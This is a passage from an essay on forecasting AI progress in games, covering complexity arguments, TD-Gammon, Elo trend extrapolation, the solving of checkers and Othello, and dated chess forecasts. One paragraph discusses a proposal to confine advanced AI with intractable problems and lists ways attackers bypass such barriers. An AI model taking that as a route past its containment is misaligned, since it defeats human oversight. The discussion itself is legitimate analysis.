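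Writers have applied the same reasoning to AI that designs better AI. Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could copy itself to produce a successor just as intelligent as itself.

Complexity is still some guide to difficulty. In *Complexity no bar to AI*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter defends complexity as a decent heuristic, especially when it refers to the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. That average is a better measure than the worst case, but it depends on which inputs occur. Forecasters usually have to estimate it by running programs on typical inputs, much as Jones measured the compute needed for larger Hex boards by training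 agents on them.

### Getting from a theorem to a date

A forecaster who wants to get a date from an intractability proof needs to know how large the real problem is, how steeply the number of steps rises with its size, and how much computing power will be available, none of which the proof provides. For example, 2ⁿ and 2^(n/100) both grow exponentially, but for an input of 1,000 bits the first is about 10³⁰¹ steps and the second is 1,024. The "next few decades" claim by van Rooij and colleagues therefore depends on further assumptions about the computation required, and would even if their theorem applied to human data.

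Myhrvold wrote that running over rough terrain and interpreting body language were "all but impossible" for machines of the time and the foreseeable future. These were judgements about technology that no theorem supported. He also cited chess and Go as games that computers already played at superhuman levels. Gwern notes that these examples undercut the argument, because generalized versions of both games are at least as hard as the problems that were supposed to remain beyond computers.

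Some tasks are out of reach for any computer. None will ever list all 2³⁰⁰ strings of 300 bits, because there are more of them than atoms in the observable universe. But people can't do this either, so the limit gives them no advantage over machines. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that machines could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems quickly, because they would only need imperfect shortcuts that work better than ours.

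The investment firm Pebblebed proposes on its blog that intractable problems be used to confine advanced AI, arguing that complexity results hold however intelligent the system is. Cryptography already uses hard problems in this way, but attackers often get around the encryption without solving them. Gwern lists methods used by the US National Security Agency, such as stealing keys, planting hardware in computers on their way to buyers and inserting back doors into software.

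## The view that learning and performance trends set the date

Forecasters can't tell from position counts or hardness proofs how soon people will find better methods. One alternative is to judge whether programmers can write a good evaluation function for the task, or whether a program can learn one. Another is to extrapolate from past performance without considering how the task works.

### The experience obstacle

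Allis's thesis, which supplied the standard size figures, is also an early source for the first approach. He found that a single obstacle, the inability to gain experience, kept programs from beating the best human players across fifteen games. People who lose to a certain formation remember it and recognize similar ones later. A typical program of 1994 had only the patterns that its programmers had written into the evaluation function, and it had to search deeper to make up for each missing one.

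The checkers program Chinook searched about 20 ply ahead, but the world champion, Marion Tinsley, knew patterns whose value a search would reveal only after 50 ply or more. Even with perfect move ordering, searching 30 ply deeper multiplies the work by about five million in checkers and about 10³⁶ in Go.

Chess programs can't search thirty extra ply either, but they often don't need to. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead, and captures within a few moves, which a ten-ply search will find, decide many games. A chess program can therefore play well with crude judgement. Go has no score as easy to calculate. A group of stones may go many moves before its survival is clear, so a player has to judge it by its shape. Searching a few ply deeper does little to make up for not knowing the shapes.

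The best Go programs of 1994 played like weak club members, and Allis thought a novice could beat them after a few hundred games. Lack of effort did not explain their weakness, since strong amateur players had written two leading programs and large cash prizes were on offer.

Bridge programs were also weak, although a bridge player never has more than thirteen cards to choose from. They struggled mainly to interpret the bids, which give vague information about hidden cards. Programmers had to specify which hands each bid might describe, whereas people learn this by playing.

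Allis expected people to stay ahead in Go and bridge for at least another decade. But programs' inability to learn from experience supports only the forecast that they will master these games at some unspecified time after they gain that ability.

### How TD-Gammon taught itself

Deep search was impractical in backgammon because two dice can fall in 21 ways, each allowing about 20 legal moves, giving several hundred continuations per position. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that overcame this obstacle by learning to evaluate positions through self-play.

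The network estimates the chance of each possible result from a given position. In training it chose the moves for both sides, always taking the one it rated highest. After each move, the program adjusted the network's weights (the numbers that determine its estimates) by the formula

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k),

where the sum runs over every step k from 1 to t. Y(t) is the estimate at step t, and ∇Y(k) is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate at step k fastest. The constant α controls the size of the adjustment, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back it reaches.

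Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, and a move later gives White 70%. The first estimate was probably too low, so the program raises it. If λ is 0.5, the estimate one step earlier gets a correction half as strong, and the one before that a quarter as strong. At the end of the game, the program uses the actual result in place of the next estimate, so over many games the results improve the estimates for earlier positions.

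The network began with random weights, and its first games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, and the new program became much stronger than any earlier program.

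According to Allis, TD-Gammon reached world-class play after 1.5 million games against itself. At normal game lengths, those games contain about 80 million positions, less than a trillionth of backgammon's 10²⁰. The program must therefore have generalized from a tiny sample.

Successive versions of the program lost by 13 points over 51 games against top players, by 7 points over 38 games, and by one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Because of dice luck, 40 games are too few to show who was better. But Robertie judged the program to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans, and experts changed how they played several opening rolls after seeing its analysis.

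TD-Gammon is evidence against using the branching factor to predict dates. Backgammon has about as many continuations per position as Go, but TD-Gammon came close to champion level years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. This result is consistent with predictions based on the number of positions, since backgammon has far fewer positions than chess.

The result did not imply that Go would soon follow. Tesauro thought backgammon was unusually easy to learn by self-play. The dice force a program to explore varied positions, and small changes on the board usually produce small changes in the chance of winning. A program can play better than a typical beginner using simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad". In chess and Go, a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it, so Tesauro guessed that a program using rules this simple might play worse than a beginner.

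Pollack and Blair's *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* provides some support for the idea that the game itself helped. They produced a competitive backgammon network without temporal-difference learning, using simple hill-climbing, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that improve play.

### Extending the performance curve

The second approach doesn't need an explanation of what makes a game hard. If ratings rise by a steady amount each year, then

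crossing year = current year + (human rating − machine rating) / yearly gain.

A program rated 2000 that gains 40 points a year will match a champion rated 2800 in 20 years. Forecasters extrapolated chess ratings this way, and researchers now do something similar with the time horizons of language models.

The formula assumes that people and machines are rated on the same scale, the human rating stays constant and the yearly gain stays the same. Even the past gain depends on the choice of data. A chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) shows chess programs rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports an average gain of 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019. An 800-point gap takes 17 years to close at the first rate and 21 at the second.

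Thompson and colleagues also estimated how much of the gain came with faster hardware. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, so exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear growth in playing strength. Chess programs used 38% more computing power each year, which by this estimate accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 Elo points they gained annually.

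They found the same pattern outside games. Ten times more computing cut the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. It was also associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in BP's success rate at exploratory offshore drilling, after adjusting for easy sites running out. In protein structure prediction, it was associated with a gain of 6.7 points on a 100-point scale, though that estimate is based on only five systems.

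At the measured rates, a millionfold speed-up would add about 1,450 rating points in chess and 1,480 in Go. This counts against the argument from search depth, which implied that the gain would be far larger in chess. The comparison is rough because the study measured computing differently in the two games and inferred Go ratings from opponents' ranks and handicaps.

The rates also include some of the gains from better methods, because programs improved over the same decades as computers. Regan (2014), in *The New Chess World Champion*, wrote that each doubling of speed added about 30 Elo, or only about 100 points per tenfold increase. Some of the difference may be due to diminishing returns at the top. But Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a single 1994 personal computer, several years before Deep Blue did with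 far more hardware.

### When the curve bends

A trend forecast fails if the yearly gain changes, for example because of diminishing returns. Regan noted that the estimated gain per doubling of speed had fallen from 50 Elo to 30 over a decade. If speed doubles every two years, the yearly gain falls from 25 points to 15, and the time needed to close a 300-point gap grows from 12 years to 20.

New methods can have the opposite effect. In 2006, a technique called Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by playing out many simulated games, sharply improved Go programs. Thompson and colleagues calculate an average gain in Go of 84 Elo a year, but their data extend past AlphaGo, so that figure wasn't available to anyone forecasting AlphaGo's arrival. Differences in computing explain 88% of the variation in strength among chess programs but only 49% among Go programs. Go programs typically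 fell about 400 Elo above or below the fitted line, equal to almost five years of average progress.

Funding also affects when a program masters a game. Spending on chess hardware peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue was playing Kasparov, and then fell. The cost of Go systems jumped in 2008, when MoGo's developers used supercomputers, and again with AlphaGo. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Chips had become about 100 times better, and AlphaGo used 75 times as many of them. At 246 Elo per tenfold increase, the additional chips would add about 460 points, or more than five years of average progress. A forecaster extrapolating from earlier programs would have had to guess that a company would pay for them.

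### Difficulty measured on people

Ratings also provide a measure of difficulty that doesn't require counting positions. Regan describes one from László Mérő's 1990 book *Ways of Thinking*. The depth of a game is the number of steps in skill from a typical adult beginner to the world champion, where the stronger player at each step scores 75% against the weaker. In chess a step is about 200 Elo points, so there are 11 steps from a beginner at 600 to Kasparov's 2800 in 1990.

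Regan recalled the values for other games from a discussion of the book that he had not kept. Robertie made a similar count, which appears in The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014). *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) gives lower bounds using a 60% step, which is only about 70 Elo points.

| Game | Mérő's depth, from memory (75% steps) | Robertie's count (75% steps) | Lower bound (60% steps) |
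|---|---|---|---|
| Go (19 × 19) | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Shogi | 14 | – | 11 |
| Chess | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| Bridge | 11 | – | – |
| Backgammon | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Checkers | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Poker | – | 8 | 1 |

Go is far ahead of the rest in all three counts, but the numbers are rough. Cauwet and colleagues also report a count, using 75% steps, of only 13 levels in Go, about half of Mérő's figure and a third of Robertie's.

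Some of the differences come from the choice of contest. Robertie treated a 25-point backgammon match, which lasts about as long as a tournament chess game, as one contest. Luck matters much more in a single game of backgammon, so counting single games gives fewer steps. Regan points out that anyone can reduce a game to a depth of one by letting a coin decide half of all results, which caps the best player's score at 75% without making the game easier to learn. One proposal, from the forum discussion *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, is to measure how quickly a program's Elo rises with computation instead. Cauwet and colleagues conclude that deep games are hard for computers, but that shallow ones such as backgammon and poker are not necessarily easy.

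The extrapolation formula can use depth instead of the rating gap. At the end of 2014, people were barely holding off computers at shogi, which has a depth of 14. Go was 11 steps deeper, and at the recent pace of computer chess each step took about nine years, so people would have stayed ahead at Go for another 99 years. Regan warned against relying on this figure because chess programs had also improved through better methods, sometimes in jumps. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about 15 months after the end of 2014.

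### Where the two approaches disagree

Slow progress in Go meant that mastery was far away if trends set the date, but only that programs could not yet learn the game if learning set it. In the second case, the pace could change once programs could learn. Two days after publishing the post with the 99-year figure, Regan added that neural networks trained on professional Go games had "recently leaped" towards recognizing good positions. A forecaster watching for learning would have taken this seriously, though it still didn't give a year for mastery.

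Backgammon shows how inaccurate a trend can be when a program starts to learn. By Robertie's estimates, the best program of 1979 would have lost about 0.35 points per game to world-class players, and the first TD-Gammon, in late 1991, about 0.22. A line through those two results reaches parity around 2013. TD-Gammon had almost reached parity by 1994, with more training and a two-ply search.

Chess supports the trend view better. Allis saw the experience obstacle more clearly in chess than in checkers, and was unsure whether brute force alone would overcome it. Moravec attributes the rise of chess programs to a few good ideas and especially to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences the programs could explore. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining 200 million positions a second, using an evaluation function that people had largely designed.

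## Did size predict which games would be completely solved?

Deep Blue beat Kasparov after examining a tiny fraction of the positions in chess, but one way of solving a game requires a program to visit every position. If the number of positions ever predicts when computers will master a game, it should predict when they will solve one.

### Methods of solving a game

The most direct method is retrograde analysis, which works backwards from the end of the game. A program first lists the positions where the game is over and records who has won. It then marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. It repeats this marking until no more positions can be marked. In most games the positions left over are draws, since neither side can force a win from them.

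Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues used this method for part of their solution of checkers (*Checkers Is Solved*, 2007). They started with the 120 positions that have one piece, went on to the 6,972 with two, and continued up to ten. This order works because captured pieces never return, so a position with three pieces can only lead to positions with three or fewer.

Allis calls checkers a converging game because the number of possible positions shrinks as play goes on. Othello diverges because every move adds a disc and the number of possible positions grows until near the end, so a database of late positions would be too big to store.

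Forward search starts from the opening position instead. Alpha-beta is one method, but many solvers use proof-number search, which Allis helped to invent. For each unfinished position, the program keeps a lower bound on how many more positions it must examine to prove the result. It always searches next where that bound is lowest, so it tends to follow lines where the opponent has few replies.

Some games also allow proofs by threats. A go-moku player with four stones in a row threatens to complete five, so the opponent has to block at once. If a series of such threats ends in two at the same time, the opponent can't block both and loses. The opponent has hardly any choice along the way, so the proof is close to a single line of moves and the program can ignore the rest of the game tree.

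Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) surveyed solved games and sorted them by both size measures. Their four groups, with examples from Hsu, are:

- Games with few positions and a small tree, such as Connect Four and Qubic (four in a row on a 4 × 4 × 4 cube), which any method can solve.
- Games with few positions and a large tree, such as nine men's morris, which need brute force.
- Games with many positions and a small tree, such as go-moku, which need knowledge of the game, including its threats.
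- Games with many positions and a large tree, which no existing method can solve.

The usual size estimates don't fit these groups. Go-moku's estimated game tree is 10²⁰ times as large as that of nine men's morris, yet go-moku is classed as having a small tree and nine men's morris a large one.

Part of the trouble is that "decision complexity", which van den Herik and colleagues concluded was more important than the number of positions, has two meanings. Hsu uses it for the size of the game tree, while Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues use it for the difficulty of choosing correct moves. Go-moku is easy by the second definition, since a threat often forces the reply. But nobody can calculate this difficulty from the rules, so it isn't a measure of size.

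### The forecasts for 2000 and 2010

In 1990 Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg predicted that five games would be solved by 2000. Ten years later, van den Herik's group predicted three for 2010. The table shows both sets of predictions alongside the dates when the games were solved.

| Game | State-space complexity | Forecast | Year of solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubic | 10³⁰ | Solved by 2000 | 1980 |
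| Connect Four | 10¹⁴ | Solved by 2000 | 1988 |
| Go-moku | 10¹⁰⁵ | Solved by 2000 | 1992 |
| Nine men's morris | 10¹⁰ | Solved by 2000 | 1993 |
| Awari | 10¹² | Solved by 2000, then by 2010 | 2002 |
| Checkers | 10²¹ | Solved by 2010 | 2007 |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | Solved by 2010 | 2023 |

Four of the five games on the 1990 list had been solved by 2000, but this overstates the forecasters' success. They already knew that Connect Four had been solved, and they hadn't heard that Oren Patashnik had solved Qubic a decade earlier. Only the other three games were real forecasts. Go-moku and nine men's morris were solved well before the deadline, and awari was solved two years after it.

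The 1990 forecasters can't have been ranking games by the number of positions, because they included go-moku and left out checkers. Twelve of the fifteen Olympiad games have no chance or hidden information. The five of these with the fewest positions are nine men's morris, awari, Connect Four, checkers and Othello, and only two of them had been solved by 2000. Three of the five with the smallest game trees had been solved by then, compared with four of the games the forecasters picked.

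By contrast, the three games on the list for 2010, awari, checkers and Othello, were the unsolved games with the fewest positions among the same twelve, and they were solved in order of size. This is the best result for state-space complexity in the record of solved games, but size didn't predict the dates. Checkers has nine orders of magnitude more positions than awari and was solved five years later, while Othello has seven orders of magnitude more than checkers and took another sixteen years.

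Awari is the clearest case of a successful forecast based on size. In 1994 Allis put the limit for listing every position of a game at about 10¹¹ positions. Awari, in which players sow stones around a board and capture them, was roughly ten times too big. Allis estimated that two terabytes of disk would be enough, and that such hardware would take several years to become available because solving awari was nobody's priority. In 2002 John Romein and Henri Bal evaluated all 889,063,398,406 reachable positions on 144 processors, according to Müller, and found that the game is a draw.

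### Solving checkers and Othello

Checkers was too big to solve with a full database of positions, as awari had been. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues count 5 × 10²⁰ positions and estimate that storing them all would take about 10¹⁸ bytes, even with excellent compression. Forward search alone also looked infeasible. A perfectly ordered alpha-beta search would examine about 10²¹ positions, even under assumptions they call unreasonably optimistic.

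The checkers proof combined endgame databases with a forward search. The databases covered all 3.9 × 10¹³ positions with ten pieces or fewer, and because captures are compulsory, a forward search soon reaches one of these positions. The search examined only about 10¹⁴ positions. Together, the databases and the search covered roughly one in every 3.6 million positions in the game.

The work also depended on hardware. The team started in 1989, finished the eight-piece databases in 1996 and then stopped because the problem was still too hard. When they started again in 2001, they repeated those seven years of database work in a month.

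In 1994 Allis considered a solution to Othello very unlikely. The game had too many positions to list, its search tree and endgame were too large for search or databases, and it had no sudden wins that a program could force with threats. He thought it could be solved in the coming decades only if somebody discovered a hidden structure in the game. Yet six years later a group that included van den Herik, who had supervised Allis's thesis, forecast a solution by 2010. The number of positions in Othello had not changed, so it can't explain why the two forecasts differed.

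Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that the game is a draw, and needed no hidden structure to do it. He used alpha-beta search with a modified version of Edax, an existing Othello program. The proof had three stages:

1. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, treating mirror images as the same, and had Edax estimate the result of each.
2. He selected 2,587 of these positions whose estimated results, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw.
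3. He searched forward from the selected positions to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and had Edax solve those to the end of the game.

All 2,587 estimates proved correct. The third stage examined about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, or one for every seven billion in the game. In the best case, alpha-beta search examines the square root of the tree size, which by the usual estimate would be 10²⁹ positions here. That figure doesn't include the savings from storing and reusing positions, which different move orders often reach. Takizawa attributes the lower count to the way he set up the search.

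Allis was therefore right that no solution was near, but his reasons turned out not to be decisive. The 2000 forecast was right that ordinary methods would be enough, but its date was thirteen years too early. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues made a better forecast in 2007. They wrote that Othello was the next popular game likely to be solved and that it would take considerably more resources than checkers, though they gave no date.

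### Large games with short proofs

Heule and Rothkrantz argue in *Solving games* that neither size measure explains which games people have solved. They propose looking at the certificate, the list of positions for which a solver must store a move to prove the result. The table gives their figures for eight games, with the years adjusted to when the solutions were found, where known.

| Game | Year | State-space complexity | Game-tree complexity | Positions in certificate |
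|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qubic | 1980 | 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ | 2,929 |
| Connect Four | 1988 | 10¹⁴ | 10²¹ | – |
| Go-moku | 1992 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 10⁷⁰ | 138,790 |
| Nine men's morris | 1993 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | 7.8 × 10⁹ |
| Pentominoes | 1996 | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ | – |
| Domineering | 2000 | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁸ |
| Renju | 2001 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 10⁷⁰ | 813,674 |
| Awari | 2002 | 10¹² | 10³² | 8.9 × 10¹¹ |

Qubic has about 10¹⁸ times as many positions as awari, but Patashnik solved it 22 years before awari was solved. He used expert knowledge to choose the unforced moves by hand, and a computer checked that threats won the game from there. The board's 192 symmetries also helped, reducing the 249,984 ways of playing the first three moves to seven.

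Go-moku is a more extreme case. Allis's certificate contains 138,790 of the game's 10¹⁰⁵ positions, because in most lines the first player soon finds a winning series of threats. Allis used that solution to forecast that renju, a version of go-moku that forbids the first player certain moves, would take at most ten times the effort to solve if played without its special opening rules. When János Wágner and István Virág solved renju, their certificate was about six times as long as the one for go-moku. Certificate length isn't quite the same as effort, but an estimate from a similar solved game was much more useful here than the number of positions.

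A rank correlation shows how closely the order in which games were solved followed each measure. It would be 1 if people had always solved smaller games first, and about 0 if size had made no difference. Across the eight games, it is about −0.2 for the number of positions and almost exactly 0 for the size of the game tree. Adding checkers and Othello leaves both close to 0. For the six games with a known certificate, the correlation between the certificate's length and the date the game was solved is 0.77.

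That last figure makes certificate length look like a better predictor than it was. Awari's certificate is long partly because Romein and Bal evaluated every position, though a proof for the opening position alone might have needed far fewer. Faster computers also let people attempt longer proofs, so later certificates would tend to be longer even if the games were no harder. And a forecaster couldn't have used these lengths, because nobody knew them until the games had been solved.

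Heule and Rothkrantz therefore suggest judging a game by which methods suit it. They ask whether the number of positions shrinks towards the end and whether threats force the reply. On this basis they expected checkers and Hex to be solved within the decade. They were right about checkers. They listed Hex at 15 × 15, but in 2023 Müller could report complete solutions only up to 9 × 9. Othello is also a problem for this approach, because Allis had already checked it for the same features and found that none of them helped.

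### Larger boards of the same game

Size predicts much better when the rules stay the same. According to Müller, researchers solved Hex on the 6 × 6 board in 2000, the 7 × 7 in 2003, the 8 × 8 in 2009 and the 9 × 9 in 2012. In Othello, Joel Feinstein solved the 6 × 6 board in 1993, thirty years before Takizawa solved the full 8 × 8 board.

Size correctly predicted the order in which Hex boards were solved, but the waits between them were much shorter than you would expect from the number of possible positions. Each step up in board size multiplies that number by more than a million, and computers do not become a million times faster in three to six years. Most of the progress must have come from better methods, such as recognizing local patterns that guarantee a connection. Hsu records an earlier expectation that solving the 8 × 8 board would probably need a fundamental breakthrough.

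Go gives a more direct measurement. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) presents a solver for small boards under a rule that forbids repeating any earlier position. The size of the proof grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board, or 2.2 to 3.2 times per point. The number of ways to arrange stones triples with each point, so here proof size does keep pace with the number of positions. A 6 × 6 board has six more points than a 5 × 6 board, so its proof should be 100 to 1,000 times larger, and the paper describes 6 × 6 as out of reach without a qualitative advance.

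One such advance came in Sprouts, a game in which two players take turns joining dots with lines that may not cross, adding a new dot on each line. Researchers had solved the game for up to 11 starting dots before Julien Lemoine and Simon Viennot, in work published in 2012, solved every case up to 44 and a few beyond. A forecaster extending the earlier trend would have expected this result decades later. The lines often divide the drawing into regions that don't affect each other. Lemoine and Viennot's program analyses each region separately and replaces it with a single number, so it doesn't have to search every combination of moves across regions.

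### The reach of brute force

The number of positions does predict when people can list every position in a game. The checkers databases grew steadily as hardware improved. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, in *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, report 444 billion positions in the eight-piece set and 13 trillion in the enlarged set by June 2003. Müller adds a later case, Geoffrey Irving's solution of Pentago on a Cray supercomputer.

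| Year | Completed enumeration | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Nine men's morris, after the opening | 7.7 × 10⁹ |
| 1996 | Checkers, up to 8 pieces | 4.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 2002 | Awari | 8.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 2005 | Checkers, up to 10 pieces | 3.9 × 10¹³ |
| 2014 | Pentago | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

Between 1993 and 2014, the largest of these enumerations grew about tenfold every four years. If that rate continued, people could list every position in checkers in the mid-2030s and in Othello around 2060. These dates are rough, because they rest on a handful of projects that people happened to find worthwhile, but they estimate when each game should be solvable even if nobody finds a better method. The actual solutions came almost three decades earlier for checkers and almost four for Othello.

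Limit poker fits the same pattern. In two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, solving the game means finding a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Michael Bowling and colleagues did this in 2015 with a program that improved its strategy over 1,579 rounds. At each decision point, the program tracked how much better the other actions would have done and shifted towards those that would have done better. The resulting strategy is so close to perfect that a lifetime of play could not reliably reveal the difference.

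*Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) points out that methods of this kind have to store values throughout the game, so they have much the same problem of scale as enumeration. Limit poker has 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, a tenth of the number of positions in Pentago, and was solved a year after Pentago.

But size again fails to predict the computing needed when the methods differ. The poker computation took 900 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core working for a year. Othello took about 1,300 core-years, based on the search speed Takizawa reports and assuming 3-gigahertz processors. The two games needed similar amounts of computing, although Othello has about thirty trillion times as many positions as limit poker has decision points.

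To do better, forecasters would need to estimate the length of a proof before anyone has found it. Müller lists this among the long-term challenges for the field. Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues have trained neural networks to predict how much work proving a position will take, but they use the predictions to guide a search, not to forecast dates.

Checkers and Othello suggest a cruder rule, which future solutions could test, that the number of positions examined is close to the total number raised to the power two-thirds. By this rule, solving chess, which Takizawa thinks might be the next great game to be solved, would require examining about 10³⁰ positions, nearly a trillion times as many as Othello. At a growth rate of tenfold every four years, that would be possible in the late 2060s or early 2070s. But the rule is based on only two games, and for go-moku it would have been wrong by more than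 sixty orders of magnitude.

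## Chess, shogi and Chinese chess: dated forecasts against the results

Computers have been beating chess champions since Deep Blue's match against Kasparov in May 1997, though solving the game may be decades away. By 1997 people had been predicting a computer victory over the champion for forty years, so chess has an unusually long record of dated forecasts. Shogi and Chinese chess are useful comparisons because they are related games with larger game trees.

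### Early forecasts for chess

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016). He argued from the general progress of AI, saying that machines could already think, learn and create, and that their abilities would increase rapidly. His forecast was thirty years too early. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) dates the first program that could follow the rules of chess to 1958, the year after his talk.

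In *The Games Computers Play* (HuffPost UK, 2016), David Levy describes betting £500 in 1968, when he was Scottish chess champion, that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. The stake was more than half his annual salary. He won the bet in 1978, when the program Chess 4.7 scored only one and a half points against him, and he won another bet covering the next five years.

Levy was less successful when he forecast further ahead. In 1973 he speculated that no program would gain the title of International Master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction, according to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. Chess authorities did not give titles to programs, but an International Master needs a rating of 2400. Regan records in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that the program Hitech passed that rating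 in 1988. A year later Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat Levy 4–0.

In January 1988 a reporter asked Garry Kasparov whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied "No way". Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster who had once contended for the world title.

Some programmers were also pessimistic. *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), a post to an online chess group, reports that Ken Thompson expected a computer champion in 25 to 30 years. Thompson had co-created Belle, then among the strongest programs, and thought that brute force might have reached its limit. The post's writer guessed 25 to 40 years. He expected the champion program to need tens or hundreds of thousands of stored chess patterns to cut down its search. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 16 years after the post,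 mostly by searching faster.

### How much an extra ply was worth

Thompson had good data on the value of search, because he had played copies of Belle against each other in the late 1970s. In his first experiment, each copy played 20 games against an identical copy that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply copy scored 4 points and the four-ply copy scored 16. A score converts to a rating gap by the formula

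gap = 400 × log₁₀(winner's points / loser's points),

so 16 points to 4 is a gap of about 240 Elo. The four-ply copy did a little better against the five-ply copy, losing by 14.5 to 5.5, which is a gap of about 170. These are small samples. With a margin of one standard error, the first result is compatible with anything from about 160 to 360 Elo.

Regan summarizes the gain as a steady 200 Elo per extra ply. Thompson and Joe Condon then ran a larger experiment in which copies of the program, searching from four to nine ply, all played each other. They found that the gains shrank beyond seven ply.

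Hsu and colleagues used the 200-point figure to forecast how strong Deep Thought's successor would be. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and had performed at slightly above 2600 since reaching that speed. They planned a machine at least a thousand times faster. Each extra ply takes about six times as long with alpha-beta search, so the extra depth would be

log 1,000 / log 6 ≈ 3.9 ply.

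At 200 points per ply, the added search depth is worth about 770 points. The forecast was that the machine would reach a rating of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record, and that with other planned improvements it might win "perhaps as soon as 1992".

In the same year Hans Berliner, who had developed Hitech, drew the opposite conclusion from his own self-play experiments. In a paper Regan quotes, Berliner and his colleagues wrote that projections had repeatedly overestimated the gain from deeper search, and concluded that more depth without more chess knowledge would not produce championship play in the foreseeable future.

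Deep Blue's strength fell between these two forecasts. It examined 200 million positions a second, about 270 times as many as Deep Thought, enough to search 3.1 ply deeper. If each extra ply added 200 points, Deep Blue should have played at about 3220. But its score of 3½–2½ against an opponent rated about 2800 corresponds to only 2860. Regan estimated its rating from the quality of its moves and got 2850, give or take 190 points. These figures imply that each extra ply added about 80 points. This estimate is rough because the match had only six games and Deep Thought's rating was on the American scale, which differs somewhat from the international one.

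A forecast that allowed for diminishing returns would have been closer. Robinson (1995) extrapolated Thompson's results and estimated that above a rating of 2500, each doubling of speed added about 40 points. Deep Blue was about eight doublings faster than Deep Thought, which implies a rating of about 2920.

Berliner's claim never had a clean test because IBM's team added chess knowledge as well as speed. Deep Thought's evaluation function had about 120 parameters set in software. Deep Blue's had 8,150, and the team adjusted them by hand with advice from grandmasters, according to Igami's *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017).

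The Belle results may also explain why Thompson's date was too late. In 2005 he recalled estimating that a program would be world class at 12 or 13 ply, about the depth Deep Blue reached. Belle searched about eight ply in the early 1980s. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the missing four or five ply would have taken 20 to 25 years, close to his forecast. But the top speed of chess machines rose from 120,000 positions a second around 1986 to 200 million in 1997, doubling about once a year. Thompson may therefore have been right about the depth but underestimated how fast the hardware would improve, although his recollection dates from long after the match.

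### Extending the rating curve

A forecaster could have extrapolated from ratings instead of search depth. According to Hsu and colleagues, programs reached the level of an average tournament player, about 1500, in 1966. They passed 2000 in 1979 and 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought was rated 2552 in 1990. The table extends the line from each pair of dates to 2800. That was a reasonable target even before Kasparov reached it, because Bobby Fischer had peaked at 2785.

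| Period used | Gain per year | Points still needed | Forecast year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1979 | 38 | 800 | 2000 |
| 1979–1983 | 50 | 600 | 1995 |
| 1983–1990 | 50 | 248 | 1995 |

In 1983, for example, programs had gained 200 rating points in four years and needed another 600. At 50 points a year, that would take until 1995, two years before Deep Blue won. Starting from a rating of 2250 instead and assuming 45 points a year also gives 1995.

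These results make the method look slightly better than it is. Nobody published these three forecasts, and the milestones come from an article written in 1990. The choice of target also affects the forecast, since someone who chose a rating of 2700 as the target in 1983 would have predicted 1993.

Levy published a forecast of this kind, but accounts of its date differ. Levy (1986), in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, extrapolated the ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985. The line reached world champion level in 1994, according to Phelps and Whitley (1993), in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*. This online discussion took the figure from a 1991 book Levy had co-written. In his 2016 article, Levy says he predicted 1997. Either date would be impressive from eleven years away, but 1994 is the safer one to credit him with because the discussion recorded it before the 1997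 match.

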